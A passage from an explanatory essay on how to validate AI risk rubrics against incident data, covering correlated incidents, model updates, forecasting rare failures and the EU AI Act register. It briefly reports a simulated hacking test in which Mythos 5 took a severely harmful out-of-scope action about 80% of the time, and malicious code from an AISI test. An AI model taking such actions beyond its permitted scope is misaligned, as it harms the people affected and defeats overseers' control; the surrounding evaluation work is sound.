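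Incidents that share a cause provide even less information than their number suggests. Suppose the 50 incidents come from ten AI models with five incidents each, and the rubric's results for incidents involving the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of incidents is then

$$\frac{50}{1+(5-1)\times0.5}\approx17$$

The interval for a sensitivity of 80% would widen from 67–89% to roughly 56–93%. An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling from many models, but can't do this if most products run on the same few models.

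### Systems that change after scoring

A rubric score describes a system at launch, but by the time the system causes an incident a year later, it may have a new model, new tools and different safeguards. Counting that incident for or against the original score would be unfair.

The differences between versions can be large. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task, based partly on its own incidents, whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A score for the first would say little about the second. (Anthropic is cautious about how far such simulations predict real behaviour.)

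One remedy is to give each major version its own entry in the register, with its own documents and score. If a developer replaces the model after four months, the first entry contributes four months of follow-up, and follow-up of the second begins. The auditor then compares incidents per month of use instead of incidents per deployment.

This works only if developers record their updates and someone decides which ones are major. A developer might also issue a new version as soon as complaints begin, so that the incident is counted under an entry with a new score. The auditor can guard against this by setting the rule for new entries in advance and by also reporting results for the original launch score, since a launch committee will want to know how accurate that score remains over a year of ordinary updates.

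### Harms that have not happened yet

Following every deployment cannot show how well a rubric predicts catastrophes if none have occurred. If 5,000 deployments pass without one, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.06% per deployment, which would mean 60 catastrophes in 100,000 deployments.

Tests before launch can also miss rare failures on individual inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss the failure, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts from users.

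One proposed solution, by Jones and colleagues, measures how close the system comes to failure on each test input, then fits a line to the highest results and extends the line to rarer inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real prompts labelled toxic, using the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

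They also explain why a better formula may not help. If deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, and the system's behaviour on common inputs is little guide to its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can work. They propose training the system itself so that its failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, a password game and a small simulated world with traps, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14. Both settings are artificial, and the method still needs a measure of closeness to failure, which may not exist for a failure nobody has thought of.

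A 1953 method for estimating how many animals in a forest belong to species the observer has not yet seen can also be used to estimate the chance of a new kind of failure. The chance that the next animal is of a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. Similarly, if six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 2,000 test runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%.

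Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper bound that a developer can check after every run. Their bound remains valid even if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks favorable, which would make ordinary confidence bounds unreliable. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than a standard bound based on the older method.

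The basic version assumes that the test runs are a random sample of future use. An extension allows the mix of tasks to differ between testing and use, which helps when the developer knows how it differs. The bound covers only how often a new kind of failure will appear, not how bad it will be, so it would be the same for a 0.3% chance of a new formatting error as for a 0.3% chance of a deleted hospital database.

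Near misses are more common than disasters, so auditors of rubrics for catastrophic harm may have to use them as the outcome. The malicious code that a human maintainer rejected in AISI's test would count as a near miss. But a rubric that predicts near misses will predict disasters only if both have much the same causes.

### What European law will add

The European Union's AI Act will create something close to the register in the example. Companies that sell AI for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, will have to enter each system in an EU database before they put it on the market. The entry must describe the system's intended purpose. Companies must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption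 of critical infrastructure.

Both duties depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

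The description of purpose could be the most valuable part for an auditor. Every registered system will have one written before launch, whether or not the system later fails, so nobody will have to reconstruct it from a news report. The database will also supply non-cases from the same source as the cases.

The register will mainly list high-risk systems, so it can't show whether the Act's tiers separate dangerous systems from safe ones, which would require data on the lower tiers too. A company will register a hiring tool once, even if a thousand employers use it. Some entries, including those for police and border systems, will be in a section that the public can't see. Incident reports will go to authorities, and a company can report only the harm it knows about.

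The test also has to wait until enough incidents have occurred. If the database had 5,000 systems on its first day and 1% of them had a serious incident each year, it would take two years to reach 100 incidents. A rubric could then first be adequately tested on these records at the end of 2029, if the authorities let someone link the incident reports to the register.
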